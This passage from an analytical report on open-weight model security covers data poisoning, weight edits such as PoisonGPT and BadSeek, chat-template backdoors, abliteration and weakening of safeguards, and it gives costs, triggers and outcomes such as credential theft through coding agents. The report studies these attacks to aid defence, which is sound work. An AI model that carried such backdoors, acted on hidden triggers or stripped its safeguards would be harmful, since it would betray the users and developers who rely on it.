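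One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which might appear on that company's machines without the attacker's help. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
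|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting an attack as successful if it works once in 32 attempts is generous to the attacker, although a busy agent might well meet the same trigger that often. The backdoor rarely appeared straight after pre-training, because the model had not yet learned to act as an agent. It appeared once clean fine-tuning had taught the model to issue commands. The later stages barely changed the 92 percent success rate. Unlike the 30B agent that Zhan and colleagues damaged by planting a backdoor, the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a standard capability test would not have detected the backdoor.

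However, these results took about 500,000 short poisoned documents, far more than 250, which made up 0.1 percent of the 100 billion training tokens. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 in a single training run, the 4B model issued the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts containing the rare string. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier experiment, so a similar amount of poison was much less effective at teaching the harmful command. Hu and colleagues did not test the company-name trigger with so few documents, and it might have worked better.

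Hu and colleagues expect models of commercial size to be at least as vulnerable, since success rose with model size in every configuration. But they trained all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, so their results show that a larger model learns more from a given mixture of poison and clean text, but not what happens when the amount of clean text also grows. Souly and colleagues tested that, but only with simple behaviours. Neither team trained a model with more than 13 billion weights, so any claim about the largest models is an extrapolation.

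Later training removes some backdoors. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one that made models answer harmful requests. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, disabled it. Hu and colleagues used preference examples from the same collection, but their backdoor survived. Those examples train a model to refuse harmful requests in conversation and have little to do with running commands. Later training may work best when it happens to cover the same behaviour as the backdoor.

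### Getting poison into a real model

Someone outside the developer can publish a poisoned page but can't make the developer train on it. Anthropic considers this the attacker's main difficulty, and points out that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The barrier may not be very high. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker might be able to manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia.

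The best-known possible case involves Pliny the Liberator, a researcher who publishes prompts that get around models' safety rules. According to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), he placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train R1, an open-weight model, and this text let users bypass the model's safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. Banerjee wrote in his earlier essay that he knew of no evidence that Pliny was secretly poisoning repositories, so the claim deserves some caution.

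The essay discusses a different model, Grok 4, whose developer trained it on posts from the social network X. So many of these posts contained Pliny's prompts that typing his name after an exclamation mark reportedly removed the model's safeguards. Banerjee thinks this was an accident. It would not count as a backdoor under this report's definition, since nobody hid the behaviour deliberately. But it suggests that a model can learn a trigger from public text and keep it through commercial training.

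Developers filter their data, but poisoned documents can look normal. In the most effective version of Hu and colleagues' attack, they read like ordinary technical writing. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 ways of cleaning poisoned data, including an AI judge told exactly how the attack worked, and none reliably removed the effect. In their experiments, though, the attacker wrote the whole fine-tuning set, which is much more control than an outsider who can only publish web pages has.

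Banerjee suggests running all the training data through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, which should eventually appear if the poisoned documents contain the trigger. This would be expensive, and the developer would need to be sure that nobody had deleted the poisoned documents after training. It could also miss backdoors that a model learns by generalising from harmless-looking examples, because the trigger may not appear in the data.

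### Insiders and intruders at an honest developer

A person inside the developer's systems can add poisoned data directly instead of relying on a crawler to find it. Banerjee and Aarne note that most fine-tuning data is private, so poisoning it usually requires inside access. They add that an insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them, and they suspect that developers check this data less carefully than web text. Developers also often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, who could tamper with them too.

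Banerjee and Aarne consider governments the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. Senior executives can override security controls, while junior engineers handle the data and weights every day with less scrutiny. They largely dismiss criminals, arguing that ransomware and data theft pay better. That seems too hasty, because the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted could run any program on a victim's machine, including ransomware.

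An intruder could also replace the finished weights with a poisoned version trained elsewhere, without touching the training data. Banerjee recommends recording a digest of the weights at each stage of training and checking the weights against it. If the swap happens before an open-weight developer publishes the model and nobody checks, the poisoned version becomes the reference copy.

He is less worried about direct edits to the weights, because crude damage such as adding random noise shows up as a sudden drop in performance from earlier checkpoints. His reasoning doesn't cover careful edits like the one Tanveer made to Phi-2.

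### Theft and alteration

Much of the work on securing weights is about theft. Security specialists call protection against theft *confidentiality* and protection against unauthorised changes *integrity*. Banerjee argues that RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* made a strong case for confidentiality but that integrity has no comparable framework.

Stealing a model's weights and tampering with the model call for different defences. A thief has to read the weights and copy them off the developer's systems, and the developer can watch for such a large transfer or slow it down. Someone who wants to alter the model needs write access rather than read access, and may need to send in very little data. The 250 poisoned documents would come to a few megabytes at most. Encrypting the stored weights and limiting outgoing traffic would not keep those documents out of the training data.

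Altering a model also harms the developer's customers, whereas stealing it leaves their product unchanged and the developer with a working model. The developer may add to the harm by recommending the altered model to customers. A developer that plans to publish its weights has little reason to fear their theft, so if it thinks of security mainly as preventing theft, it may protect them poorly in the months before release, when an intruder could still change them.

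### What this means for trust

Suppose an honest developer trains Fellgate's coding model on a web crawl containing a few hundred poisoned pages. The developer tests the model, finds nothing wrong, signs the files and publishes them. The signature is valid, but every copy of the model, including the one the developer's own staff use, contains a backdoor known only to the outsider who wrote the pages.

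Fellgate therefore needs to consider the developer's competence as well as its honesty. It can ask who could change the training data, whether the developer kept the data after training, and whether it recorded digests before publication. Good answers would be evidence against tampering by insiders and intruders, but much weaker evidence against poisoned web pages, which an honest and careful developer may miss.

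This kind of poisoning is also poor evidence against any one country's models, because the same poisoned page could end up in both American and Chinese developers' crawls. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, cites the 250-document experiment while arguing for tighter rules on Chinese models, but he grants that the difficulty of auditing AI software is not specific to China.

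## PoisonGPT and altered copies passed off as the original

An outsider can take a finished model, change its weights and publish the result as the original or as a harmless variant. This is more direct than poisoning web pages and hoping that a developer collects them. Mithril Security, a company that was developing a tool to document where models come from, demonstrated the method in 2023 with an altered model it called PoisonGPT.

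### A false fact about the moon

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the publisher name "EleuterAI", without the "h". They imagined a school using the model as a history tutor. A pupil who asked about the moon landing would get the wrong name, but a teacher who tested it with a few other questions would notice nothing.

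They used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a published method for changing a single fact in a model without retraining it. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input $x$ by large tables of weights. ROME replaces one such table $W$ with a slightly different one:

$$W' = W + uv^{\top}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad W'x = Wx + u\,(v \cdot x)$$

The method sets $v$ so that $v \cdot x$ is large when the text concerns the subject of the fact and close to zero for most other text. The extra term therefore pushes the answer towards Gagarin when someone asks about the first man on the moon, but has almost no effect on a question about the French Revolution.

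On ToxiGen, a test of how models handle toxic statements, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percent. Huynh and Hardouin conclude that a hub could not use benchmarks to filter out such models. They are right about a single false fact, since changing one answer on a 10,000-question test moves the score by only 0.01 percentage points. But ToxiGen is weak evidence for their broader claim that the model stayed accurate on everything else, because someone could falsify much of history without affecting a test about toxic language.

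The impersonation was also rather weak. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its page, so a victim had to mistype or misread the name. According to a press report archived in the AI Incident Database, the fake page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research. Huynh told the reporter that Mithril had not told Hugging Face about the upload beforehand because the model was ["mostly an educational example with little impact"]. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril publicly disclosed what the model was. None of these accounts describes anyone using the model by mistake.

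Comparing the copy's digest with the original's would have exposed the copy. But people who believe they are already on EleutherAI's page have no reason to look for another one, and a digest taken from the impostor's page would match the impostor's file.

### BadSeek and a hidden instruction

BadSeek, a model from early 2025, had an alteration more useful to an attacker than a false fact, which affects only people who ask about it. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) describes how its author retrained a small part of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The altered model behaved as if every request came with an extra instruction to include a backdoor for the author's website. When someone asked it for a web page, it added a line that loads a script from that site. Whoever controls the site could then decide what the script does to the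 page's visitors. Another version, meant for screening email, classed any message from the author's domain as safe, however malicious.

BadSeek's author needed fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics card to alter the model. Most of the weights stayed the same, and the altered model ran on the same code as the original, with no extra component for a user to notice. The author published it openly as a demonstration, under a name clearly different from Alibaba's. BadSeek therefore shows what an altered copy could contain, but not whether people would mistake one for the original.

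*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* also discusses some obvious defences. Comparing the weights with the original shows that something has changed, but an attacker could claim to have improved or quantized the model. A code reviewer may spot a strange script but miss a one-letter error in the name of a software package, and programmers often run code before anyone reviews it. Asking BadSeek for its instructions revealed the hidden one, although the author thinks an attacker could easily train the model to recite the innocent instructions instead. The author also believed that nobody could tell from the changed weights what an alteration was for. This now looks too pessimistic, since Petrowitsch and colleagues have decoded such changes into words. However, their method requires the original model, and an attacker can sometimes defeat it.

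### How much an alteration costs

Several 2026 experiments give a price or a time for altering a model. Tanveer, whose changes to Phi-2 were described earlier, tried to insert backdoors into models from 14 architecture families. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, had a language model make the edits. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* covers a test by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. In October 2026, ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* described a backdoored model running inside a coding agent.

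| Experiment | Model altered | Reported cost | Behaviour after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanveer | Phi-2 (2.78 billion weights) | 332 seconds | Writes a short fixed word |
| Liu and colleagues | Three models of about 0.8 to 3 billion weights | On average $1.74 in fees and 16.5 minutes | Calls positive reviews negative |
| Paxton-Fear, in Digital Trends | Not named | Under $100 and about an hour | Writes code that lets an attacker run commands |
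| ProjectDiscovery | Qwen2.5-7B | About $8 and 2.5 hours | Runs a program that sends out credentials |

These figures mostly cover successful runs on small models and leave out the time the researchers spent learning how to make the edits. The $1.74 paid for the language model that did the editing, which also needed a graphics card to work on.

Tanveer's study covers 18 models with between 124 million and 31.3 billion weights, but some attempts were incomplete and the results varied. In one recorded attempt on Qwen3-8B, the best score was about 0.0000004, where 1 means the model produced the intended output. Gemma-2 fell short at first but produced the exact output in three of four later attempts with other triggers, so a failed attempt does not show that a model is immune. Tanveer also got some models to write text formatted as a request to use a tool, but did not show that any software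 would have acted on it.

How well the alteration stayed hidden varied even more. Tanveer measured this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original model ($p$) and the altered model ($q$) give to each possible next token $t$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The score is zero when the two models agree exactly. Tanveer set 0.01 as the limit for a stealthy alteration. On the eight test prompts, the altered Phi-2 scored 0.000015, while the altered GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, scored 0.926 and would have been fairly easy to tell from its original. Two copies of GPT-2 that Tanveer fine-tuned honestly, with the same settings but different random starting points, differed by 0.057. That is about 3,770 times the change in Phi-2, though comparing different models gives only a rough sense of scale.

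Liu and colleagues used a version of DeepSeek Flash as the editor. They gave it a model's weights, a description of the backdoor in plain language and several hundred labelled reviews, and let it decide which weights to change and how. It produced a working backdoor in all 18 sessions. When a particular symbol appeared alone at the end of the prompt, the edited models classified 99.2 percent of positive reviews as negative. The rate was 97.6 percent on reviews from a website the editor had not seen. In one case the editor changed only 6,144 weights, or 0.0005 percent of the model.

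The editor also made the trigger fairly precise. In its first attempts, similar inputs, such as the same symbol doubled, raised the error rate by 25 to 55 percentage points. By the end of the sessions, the increase was below 4 points. The average score on seven multiple-choice tests barely changed, and a mathematics score fell by less than one point. Liu and colleagues add that overall accuracy can hide an alteration, because the total number of mistakes may stay the same if a model makes more on positive reviews and fewer on negative ones.

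Choosing between "positive" and "negative" in a fixed prompt is much simpler than writing a convincing security hole, so this experiment doesn't show whether the method would work on a large coding model. The method also saves less time than it seems to, because BadSeek had already taken only half an hour. The bigger change is that it requires less skill. Earlier methods of editing weights relied on a person who knew where to make the change, whereas here a written description was enough.

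An attacker isn't limited to one model family. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher reports planting the same backdoor in five major open-weight models with one small fine-tune each. The trigger was a concept that the model had to recognise from many small cues, which was harder to train than a fixed phrase but leaves defenders no phrase to search for. According to Digital Trends, Paxton-Fear needed only ten poisoned examples and found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones. A model's size therefore probably offers little protection against this kind of alteration, though altering the largest models requires more expensive machines.

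### Stolen credentials in Codex

ProjectDiscovery, a security company, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and connected it to Codex CLI, an OpenAI program that lets a model read files and run commands on a programmer's computer. When a request contained the trigger phrase, the model issued a command that downloaded and ran a program, which sent the project's stored credentials to a server the researchers controlled. The model issued the command on all 50 test prompts that contained the trigger and chose the correct tool on all 50 that did not. With samples this small, the true rates could be as low as about 94%.

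As in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the model had learned only the web address of the harmful program, so an attacker could replace the program later. But the backdoor does nothing if the website's host deletes the program or the victim's network blocks the connection.

Of the 625 training examples, 125 were poisoned. On a smaller model with 1.5 billion weights, 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500 made the backdoor work between 75 and 98 percent of the time. ProjectDiscovery connects these low numbers with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples needed stays about the same as models grow. Its own results can't really support that finding, since the larger model received about eight times as many poisoned examples and had a harder task, with more tools and longer instructions.

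The researchers played both attacker and victim, and put the trigger in their own requests. A real attacker would have to get the phrase into a victim's request or choose words the victim is likely to use anyway. ProjectDiscovery suggests a customer's name. Its title refers to abliterated models, which have been altered to stop refusing requests, because people often download modified weights to get them. The model in the experiment, however, was an ordinary fine-tune.

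### Changing the template instead of the weights

An attacker can get similar results without changing the weights, by altering the chat template that formats every conversation for the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, first published in February 2026, tested templates that check the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase is there, the template adds a hidden instruction ahead of any instructions from the company that runs the model. Otherwise it does exactly what the original template did.

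The researchers tried this on 18 models from seven families, using four different programs for running them. They had three goals:

| Attack goal | What happened when the trigger appeared |
|---|---|
| Make the model give wrong but plausible answers | Average factual accuracy fell from 90 to 15 percent |
| Make the model include a web address that the attacker chose | It did so more than 80 percent of the time |
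| Make an agent misuse its tools | The attack got past every defence that two standard test suites offered, over 3,868 trials |

The researchers measured no loss of quality when the trigger was absent. They also tried the attack on two agent programs that people use, BrowserUse and OpenHands. The altered files led one or the other agent to send out credentials or put harmful code into software that other people would build on.

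The attack works because models follow instructions, so training a model to follow them more reliably may make it more vulnerable. Filters that inspect a user's message for hidden commands don't help, because the message contains only an innocent phrase and the template supplies the command. Hugging Face's automatic scans didn't flag the altered files either. Such scans mostly look for files that run dangerous code when opened, whereas this template only changes what the model reads.

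Unlike weights, though, a template is text that a person can read. The researchers added fewer than ten lines to templates that may run to hundreds, so a reader could easily overlook the additions, but a program that compares the template with the developer's version would find them. The researchers counted 3,130 distinct templates among more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, the usual format for quantized models. A hub could plausibly review all of those templates, and then warn users when a file contains one that nobody has checked. The warning would not prove tampering, since an unfamiliar template might only be a volunteer's bug fix, but users would know which files to inspect.

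### What attackers have done in practice

Everything described so far was a demonstration by researchers. Real attackers on Hugging Face have mostly used model files to deliver ordinary malware. The security company Synacktiv describes malicious models that researchers found there in pickle, an old file format that can contain program code. Loading such a model could give an attacker remote access to the computer. Synacktiv mentions these files while warning about models with hidden triggers, but the pickle attacks ran as soon as someone opened the file and did not depend on the model's weights.

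A larger incident involved a fake OpenAI release. On 7 May 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer identified malicious code in the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter, as they report in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attackers had copied the description of OpenAI's real Privacy Filter model almost word for word and added a script that downloaded and ran a program for stealing credentials on Windows computers. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list within 18 hours, according to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*. Hugging Face then removed it.

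Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports 244,000 downloads, but also quotes HiddenLayer as saying the numbers "were almost certainly artificially inflated". The number of victims is unknown, but it must be smaller than the number of genuine downloads because a victim also had to run one of the attackers' scripts on Windows.

The altered templates that Düzgün found in November 2026 are more like the experiments because they changed what a model wrote, but the harm still came from an attached Windows program.

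Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a backdoor in the weights of a model in real use. The nearest candidate is Pliny's reported poisoning of DeepSeek's training data, which rests largely on his own account and would be a pre-release backdoor. The lack of cases could mean that criminals see no need for altered weights while ordinary malware still works, since malware can steal passwords as soon as someone runs it and a backdoored model has to wait for a trigger. Weight-level backdoors could also exist undetected, because scanners look for malicious code rather than hidden behaviour. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, but the experiments were cheap enough to rule out expense as the reason.

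### Taking over an abandoned name

PoisonGPT and the fake OpenAI release depended on users overlooking a difference in the publisher's name. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker can sometimes use the original publisher's exact name. A model's address on Hugging Face includes the publisher's account name. If the publisher deletes the account, somebody else may be able to register the same name and upload a different model at the same address. Software that still fetches the model by name will then receive the new files.

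The same can happen when a publisher moves a model to another account and gives up the old name. SC Media notes that this case may attract less suspicion because the model never disappears.

Unit 42 found abandoned names of this kind in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which companies use to run models. The researchers registered some of the names, including one that SecurityWeek reports belonged to a model Vertex AI still listed as verified. They uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own servers, and when Vertex AI ran it, they gained access to the part of Google's system that hosted the model. They also demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's service. SC Media reports that Google has since begun checking daily for models whose authors have deleted their accounts.

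This was also a test by researchers, and it used malicious code rather than altered weights. But someone could deliver altered weights the same way, even to a customer who hadn't mistyped or misread anything. Google's mark of approval would not have helped, and only a customer who had kept the old file's digest would notice the change.

### Who can exploit an altered copy

The original developer usually has no part in making an altered copy and can neither trigger nor repair its backdoor. The person who made the copy can exploit it, but in many cases others could too. Exploiting BadSeek depends more on controlling a website than on knowing a trigger. If the website's owner let the domain lapse, a stranger could register it and serve a script to every web page that contained the link. Similarly, anyone who took over the web address in the ProjectDiscovery model could exploit the same victims.

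Users set off PoisonGPT's false answer by asking an ordinary question, so the person who planted it does not need to exploit the model afterward. That person gains only if other people believe the answer, which would make this kind of alteration better suited to propaganda than to theft.

An altered copy reaches fewer victims than a pre-release backdoor because it doesn't affect firms that downloaded the developer's original file, or those firms' customers.

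### Winning downloads, and why popularity is a poor signal

Altering a model takes so little effort that most of the attacker's work is getting people to download it. A dishonest developer already has users for its own models, but a stranger has to use someone else's reputation or offer something the original lacks, such as a compressed version. A compressed version's digest never matches the original's, so a mismatch doesn't reveal tampering, and people already rely on volunteers for such files. Even users who read publishers' names carefully may therefore choose a stranger's file.

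Huynh and Hardouin imagine a government or large organisation making a backdoored model good enough to top Hugging Face's rankings. This would cost far more than editing someone else's model, but the model could attract even careful companies.

People who have no better way to choose between unknown publishers tend to look at download counts, but the fake OpenAI release shows that these may mean little. Its downloads were probably inflated, and heise online reports that most of its 667 likes came from automated accounts. The attackers were able to do this within a day, and the repository then reached the top of the trending list, where real users noticed it.

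Genuine downloads are not much better as evidence. Users can discover in normal use that a model is slow or bad at French, but they won't come across a well-chosen trigger that way. If the chance that any one user types the trigger is practically zero, ten times as many users make little difference. Someone who does set it off may also mistake the result for one of the model's ordinary errors. BadSeek's author makes this point about insecure code, which models sometimes write even when nobody has tampered with them.

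A repository's download count also covers every version of its files. After the attackers in Düzgün's case changed their template, the count still included downloads of the earlier file.

One advantage of popularity is that it attracts researchers. HiddenLayer found the fake release while it was near the top of the list. But the harmful part was a script that a specialist could read, and a specialist inspecting altered weights would have had much less evidence to work with.

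Suppose Fellgate wants a compressed version of its coding model and finds one uploaded by the developer, with 3,000 downloads, and another uploaded by a stranger, with 90,000. The developer's file is the safer choice, because Fellgate can check where it came from and compare its digest with the published one. If the developer offers no compressed version, Fellgate can make its own, given time and a large enough computer.

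## Abliterated models, R1 1776 and openly altered weights

Many people alter weights openly, describing what they changed, and the people who download the result usually want that change. Some remove a model's safeguards, while others try to repair a fault the developer left in.

### Models edited to stop refusing

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a break-in. An abliterated model is one that someone has edited so that it no longer refuses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that refusals in 13 open chat models depended largely on one pattern in the model's internal activity. This helps explain why an edit can remove the refusals and leave most of the model's other abilities intact.

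In 2025, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel counted thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face (*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*). Hundreds of them were made from gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released only a few months earlier. The number of uploads doesn't show how many people use the models, since one volunteer may upload dozens of versions.

Removing safeguards has been cheap for years. In 2023, *BadLlama*, by Gade, Lermen and colleagues, described stripping the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion weights for under $200. A year later, Volkov did the same to a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights in half an hour on one graphics card. A November 2026 report from the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party puts the price at "a few thousand dollars in compute" for the newest open-weight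 model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The figure is round and comes from a document arguing for action against Chinese models, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. The price has probably risen because current open models are far larger, but most users don't have to pay it, since they can download an altered model for free once someone has uploaded one.

Anyone who has the altered model can exploit it, and the harm falls mostly on people who have never heard of it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. It also cites text models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. A clerk who receives a convincing fraudulent email written by such a model has no model file to inspect or digest to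 compare.

The developer can't do much once the weights have been released. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could take down its own page, but existing copies would still work.

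People who download an abliterated model can also be victims. They expect the file to differ from the original and can't easily tell whether the stranger who made it changed anything else. This is presumably why the attackers Düzgün found in November 2026 offered their files as uncensored models.

### R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, either avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors or repeated official positions on them. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*, mentions a US report that found DeepSeek suppressed more than 85 percent of responses about human rights, democracy, Taiwan or Hong Kong. Because the weights were public, other companies could try to remove this behavior with further training.

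In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to answer questions on topics the original censored. The name refers to the year of American independence. According to Perplexity's announcement, human experts identified about 300 censored topics, which the company used to build a classifier that recognised questions on them in several languages. It then collected 40,000 prompts and trained the model on factual answers to them. To test the model, people and other language models judged whether its answers to more than 1,000 examples were evasive. The company reported that R1 1776 answered the questions and had kept its reasoning ability.

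Microsoft followed in April 2025 with MAI-DS-R1, a version of R1 further trained on about 350,000 examples in many languages on topics where people had reported bias, plus 110,000 examples about safety and refusing harmful requests. In Microsoft's tests, the model answered 99.3 percent of prompts on blocked topics, about the same as R1 1776 and a little over twice the rate of the original R1. Microsoft also found that it produced less harmful content than either model. The extra safety examples may explain this, since Perplexity had concentrated on censorship.

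Both companies tested their own models, and an outside test was less favourable to Perplexity. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager and colleagues used an automated search, rather than a prepared list, to find subjects that a model avoids. They tried it on a smaller R1 1776 model with 70 billion weights. The full-precision version did well, but a quantized version again gave refusals in line with the Chinese government's positions. The loss of precision apparently brought back some of the behaviour that Perplexity had trained away. Many users can only run a quantized version, so a company that repairs a model should test quantized versions too.

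Huawei and Zhejiang University changed R1 in the opposite direction, training DeepSeek-R1-Safe to avoid politically sensitive content as well as toxic speech and incitement to crime. They published the model openly. According to Jackson, it scored within 1 percent of the original on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and DeepSeek does not appear to have been involved. Each of these modifiers called its change an improvement, so a user who knows that a model has been "made safe" or "uncensored" still needs to know whose standards were used.

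### Why a successful repair doesn't rule out a backdoor

If Fellgate chose R1 1776 because it feared a hidden backdoor in R1, it would be reading too much into the fact that an American company, Perplexity, had cleaned the model. R1's censorship was easy to find because anyone could ask about Tiananmen Square and read the answer. Perplexity therefore knew what to put in its training examples and what to look for in the model's answers, which nobody can know for a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

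Testing has the same weakness. Suppose a trigger would turn up in one ordinary prompt out of ten million. If a tester tries 1,000 prompts chosen at random, the chance that at least one contains the trigger is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1000} \approx 0.0001$$

or about one in 10,000. The backdoor could work every single time and still pass. Perplexity's prompts were not random, since they were mostly about subjects censored in China, so they would be even less likely to contain, say, the name of a payment library in a code file. If one did, a judge looking for evasive answers about Taiwan might not notice a security hole.

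Perplexity's retraining of R1 might accidentally remove a backdoor, as training on pirate-style answers sometimes did in the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, but Perplexity would have no way of knowing. Comparing R1 1776 with R1 would show only the changes Perplexity made.

Fellgate would also have to trust one more company. Perplexity and Microsoft had full control of the weights while retraining them, so an employee at either could have added a backdoor. There is no sign that anyone did, but users of a repaired model have the retraining to check as well as the original training.

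### Safeguards that survive in someone else's hands

A developer that expects others to alter its model can try to make harmful alterations harder. Filters on prompts and outputs don't help, because whoever runs the model can turn them off. The developer has to build the protection into the weights or decide not to publish them.

One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. A model that has never learned how to do something can't be talked or edited into doing it until someone teaches it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still performed poorly on that subject after further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. They were much more resistant than models protected by earlier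 methods. Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information in the prompt, so an attacker who can find the right documents could get around some of the protection.

How well filtering works seems to depend on the subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field, but not simpler tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to answer harmful requests. Results for narrower scientific topics have also been disappointing, and one attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers often don't disclose how much data they removed, so it is hard to say why results differ. O'Brien and colleagues' method needed less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model, but it discarded many harmless documents. A developer might not find out that its filter was poor until the end of a long training run.

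In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates the fine-tuning an attacker might do and adjusts the weights so that it has less effect. A related method, unlearning, is meant to erase knowledge from the model. The evidence for both has been discouraging. Qi and colleagues, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that safeguards that had looked durable could fail after small changes to the attack. Che and colleagues (2025) undid leading unlearning methods within just 16 steps of fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss this research, and they may be right. But Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make them harder to remove.

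How expensive a safeguard needs to be to remove depends on the attacker. One that costs $50,000 to remove would deter most amateurs, but it would do little to deter a government or a criminal group that expected to earn the money back. Once somebody uploaded the altered weights, the safeguard would stop protecting anyone.

A developer can also assume that safeguards will fail and measure how dangerous the model would be without them. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks in biology and computer security, and found that even this version performed below o3, a closed model it already offered. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models and released it. This seems a much better test than checking whether the unmodified model refuses harmful requests, but its result depends on the testers' skill and on what people discover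 after release. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI set its own standard without outside oversight, and that the standard moves as other models improve. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own service or to selected users, watches how they use it, and later decides whether to publish the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for such tiers, with access widening as the developer demonstrates that the model is safe. The early stages are useful because the developer can still withdraw access, which it can't do after publishing the weights.

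According to the journalists Ding and Anderson, in August 2026 Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, carried out security reviews of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights, which gave them some time to make repairs. The House committees say that in September an American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model able to build complete cyberattacks on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept out of general release. Staging the release therefore gave defenders a head start before the capability became available to everyone.

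### Chinese developers begin to hold back

Until late 2026, leading Chinese companies mostly published their weights, and Beijing let them. *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, in Tech Policy Press, notes that even when Xi Jinping spoke in favour of open source, he called for "security and controllability". By November, several companies had become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba announced the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

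The companies had more than one reason to weaken their models or keep the weights. In October, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike had reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. That month, China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Under the draft, language models that the ministry considers "world-leading" could also face restrictions abroad. A company may be worried about misuse, about the ministry, or about giving away a product it could sell, and outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart.

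It is uncertain whether the weakened models will stay weak. Ding and Anderson quote Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, who considers removing offensive cybersecurity material from the training data a good balance of cost and effect but says no method eliminates the risk completely. The companies also want their models to be good at defence, and finding a security hole to fix it takes many of the same skills as finding one to exploit. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the unsolved problems of data filtering. A user of open weights would try to restore the missing abilities through further training, but Ding and Anderson describe no test of whether this would work.

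DeepSeek went further by setting out conditions for withholding weights in a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, published on 3 December 2026. The document had disappeared from its website by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site 观察者网 based on copies users had saved. The article gives no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether the policy still applies.

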